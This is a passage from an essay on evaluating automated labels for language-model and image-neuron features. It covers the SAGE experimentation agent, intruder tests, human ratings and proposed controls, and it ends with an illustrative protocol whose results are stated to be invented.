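Testing an explainer on functions with known answers measures how reliable it is, but can't show whether its label for a particular real feature is right. All of FIND's word functions respond to concepts that have names, so an explainer that strongly favours familiar concepts has an advantage on them that it might not have on real features. Measuring projection would require functions with unfamiliar rules, like the one for capitalised words after a comma, and functions with no rule at all.

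### Letting the explainer run experiments

An explainer that can write new inputs is not limited to the probe dataset. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that uses GPT-5 in every role. The agent starts with a feature's ten top-activating passages and proposes several labels (four in the main experiments). For each label, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the label is right, runs the text through the target model and checks the result. It then accepts, rejects or revises the label, or keeps it and tries a different text.

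The experiments corrected some labels that were too broad. Neuronpedia's label for one feature described English negative contractions ending in "n't". The feature stayed inactive when the agent tested "won't" and "don't", so the agent narrowed the label to "can't". For another feature, about locks in program code, the agent confirmed that the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate it.

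Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the Neuronpedia method, using GPT-5 for both, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the label that activate the feature at least half as strongly as its best example. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for the Neuronpedia method. The correlation between predicted and actual activations on existing text was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for the Neuronpedia method.

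The larger gain, in generative accuracy, is partly a result of the design, because SAGE keeps labels that produce activating text, which is what that metric tests. In the printed examples, SAGE's labels are also much longer than Neuronpedia's, so they give the scorer more information. The smaller gain is better evidence that the labels improved, because SAGE did not select for it directly. Ten features per layer are too few to say much about any one layer.

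SAGE mostly tests whether a label's predictions come true. This exposes labels that are too broad, like the one about contractions. But with the label "European cities", the agent could make the same mistake as a scorer and write more lists of cities with commas. It would need a negative test, a text that the label predicts will *not* activate the feature.

In their prompt, Han and colleagues ask for at least one hypothesis about what should leave the feature inactive, and a reviewing step can request negative tests such as "She left for Paris." But the reviewer is the same model as the explainer, it may suggest at most two or three tests per hypothesis, and all the hypotheses come from the same ten passages. Han and colleagues don't report how often a negative test changed a label, so it isn't clear how much these precautions help.

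The agent in Parkhamchuk and Payne's *Automating Interpretability with Agents* can look beyond the top passages by sampling from the whole range of activations and searching for similar passages that leave the feature inactive. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also describes a loop of testing and refinement, in which one agent extracts features and another explains them. These methods take far more computing than generating a single label. When Han and colleagues varied the number of starting hypotheses, SAGE used at least 26,500 tokens per round of testing.

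### Finding the odd passage out

Before judging whether a label is right, researchers can first check whether the examples have anything in common. The intruder test from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* uses five passages. Four activate the feature at a similar strength. A person or model has to pick out the fifth, which activates other features but not this one. The test highlights the active tokens in the four and random tokens in the fifth, so that the highlighting doesn't reveal the answer.

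People scored above 80% on a third of the 105 features they judged and below 30% on one in seven, where guessing would average 20%. If an explainer writes a confident, specific label for a feature on which people scored below 30%, the label either describes something that people missed or is made up.

The researchers did the human part of the test themselves. They used only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features, so each feature's score is rough. But a language model can do most of the work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83, and people usually did better than the model, so it wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. A small model that only compares passages for similarity did nearly as well at much lower cost, though the researchers had to train it for the task.

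Human intruder scores correlated at only 0.48 with detection scores for the same features, so some features must have examples that clearly belong together but labels that predict poorly, or the reverse.

A variation of the test shows how much a feature's meaning can depend on how strongly it activates. All five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When four were among the strongest activations and the fifth was among the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If a feature had a single meaning that was either present or absent, the model should have done no better than chance, which is 20%.

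Ten travel passages with highlighted cities would easily pass this test, but the explainer could still overlook the commas. The test also fails features whose pattern is real but hard for readers to notice.

### Human ratings beyond the top examples

People can also judge a finished label, but most studies have shown them only a neuron's top-activating pictures. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimated how well labels for image neurons match activations across a whole dataset. Raters saw 15 pictures at a time and selected those that contained the named concept. The label's score is the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations.

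Rating every picture would be too expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated a cost of about $600 for one label. A random sample may contain no picture of a rare concept, so the researchers used SigLIP, an image-text model, to guess where each concept appears. They mostly chose pictures on which this guess and the neuron's activation together most influenced the correlation, then reweighted the answers to correct for the uneven sample. This reduced the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 30.

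When a concept is rare, raters' false positives can far outnumber their correct detections. In a test with known answers, the raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 pictures, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 and wrongly mark about 6,500. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine several ratings. If a concept appears in 1% of pictures, two independent "yes" answers give only a 31% chance that it is present, and three give a 75% chance.

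The final study cost about $2 per label, for 180 pictures and three raters each. The best of five labelling methods had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Two methods that use language models to write labels did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the language-model methods' reliance on top-activating pictures, which made the labels too specific.

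The best method, Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums limited to a single concept, chooses its labels with SigLIP. The researchers could also combine the raters' answers with SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present. With that combination, the method scored 0.245 on one of the two networks, and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.157. When the researchers instead used the same starting probability for every picture, the scores were 0.102 and 0.093, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the method's lead on that network may therefore have come from SigLIP's estimates, even though the evaluation was meant to rely on people.

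Human raters have expectations of their own, and the researchers warn that non-experts could favour simple labels over ones that need specialist knowledge.

### Controls borrowed from psychology

The Chapmans discovered what their students expected by asking them about drawings the students had not seen and by pairing drawings with symptoms at random. Researchers have mostly just proposed equivalent controls for neuron labels, although some parts have been tried.

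One proposal is to measure an explainer's prior by having it label noise features. Heap and colleagues already have suitable features, from a network that received random numbers as input, but they did not use the labels to estimate a prior. Suppose an explainer gives grammatical labels to 40 of 100 noise features. If 200 of 1,000 real features also have no describable pattern, it should give about 80 of those a grammatical label. If it gave grammatical labels to 100 of the 1,000 real features, about four in five of those labels would probably be stock answers. This method requires only a few hundred extra labels per explainer. It shows what the explainer writes when a feature has no describable pattern, but not which of two plausible concepts it prefers. Testing that preference requires examples that fit two rules equally well, as in the experiments by Si and colleagues with GPT-3.

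Another control is to keep one feature's passages but highlight the tokens that activate a different feature. If the label remains "European cities", the explainer was describing the topic of the passages and not the feature. This would be more informative than exchanging all the passages of the two features, which would just exchange their labels if the explainer is reading the passages at all. Swapping the highlights can't help when both features are active on the same words.

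Explainers should also be allowed to answer "unclear", though the example labels in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* suggest that permission alone may not be enough. Researchers could test this option by counting how often the explainer uses it on noise and on functions with a known rule. An explainer that answered "unclear" equally often on both would be more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

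Finally, a label should predict better than a guess made without the activations. The same explainer could write one label from the highlighted passages and another from the same passages without highlighting. If the labels score 0.85 and 0.83, the highlighting has added almost nothing. The second label still benefits from the feature, because the passages were chosen for activating it, so a stricter comparison would withhold the passages too. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used a similar baseline for verbalisers, giving a model only the text and the question. A correct label can fail this control if the explainer could have guessed it without the activations.

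### A protocol for one feature

These controls work best in sequence, because each can rule out a bad label before the next control is run. The proposed protocol below uses the imaginary feature for capitalised words directly after a comma, and all the results and cut-offs are invented.

1. Test the explainer on 100 noise features, with "unclear" as a permitted answer. It answers "unclear" for 70, writes about grammar for 25 and names a topic for 5. *Decision:* use this explainer, but be suspicious of its labels about grammar. If it had almost never answered "unclear", change the prompt or the explainer.

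2. Collect passages from travel writing and from a mixture of ordinary text, across the whole range of activations, and set half aside for the final test. The feature is active in 600 passages. *Decision:* continue. With fewer than 50, record the feature as too rare to label.

3. Give people who have seen no label 20 intruder tests. They get 15 right. Someone who guessed would get eight or more right only about 3% of the time. *Decision:* continue. With seven or fewer, record "no visible pattern" and stop.

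4. Resample the passages and request 20 labels from each kind of text. The travel writing yields "European cities" 18 times and "place names" twice. The mixed text yields "names after a comma" 11 times, "names of people and places" 8 times and "unclear" once. *Decision:* keep all four labels, since each appeared at least twice. If most answers had been "unclear", stop.

5. Remove the highlighting from the travel passages and request 20 more labels. "European cities" appears 16 times. *Decision:* mark this label as a possible projection, because the topic of the passages is enough to produce it. Don't reject it yet, since it could still be true.

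6. Write sentences on which the labels disagree, and run them through the target model. The table shows how many of 25 sentences of each kind activate the feature.

| | Directly after a comma | Not after a comma |
|---|---|---|
| European city | 24 ("After lunch, Vienna felt quiet") | 1 ("I love Vienna") |
| Other name | 23 ("On Monday, Peter left") | 0 ("I saw Peter") |

The label "European cities" correctly predicts 52 of the 100 results, while "names after a comma" correctly predicts 96. We therefore reject "European cities" and the other two labels that don't mention the comma.

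7. Make the same routine edits for every feature, whatever its label: change capitals, punctuation, word order and language, and replace the highlighted word with another. These edits could have exposed the comma even if no explainer had mentioned it. The feature stays inactive on "on Monday, peter left" but responds to "German" in "In June, German exports rose", which is not a name. *Decision:* change the label to "capitalised words directly after a comma". If an edit changes the activation in a way the label doesn't predict, revise the label and return to step 6.

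8. Score the new label on the passages set aside in step 2, along with similar passages that don't activate the feature. Do the same for the label written without highlighting, and repeat both with five random draws. The scores average 0.94 and 0.56, and neither varies by more than 0.05 between draws. *Decision:* accept the label. If the gap had been within that variation, record the label as a guess that the activations did not improve.

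9. Publish the label with the names of the explainer and the text collections, the number of draws, and the labels rejected along the way. The routine edits included French and German sentences but no program code. *Decision:* limit the label to ordinary prose, and test it again before using it to search code.
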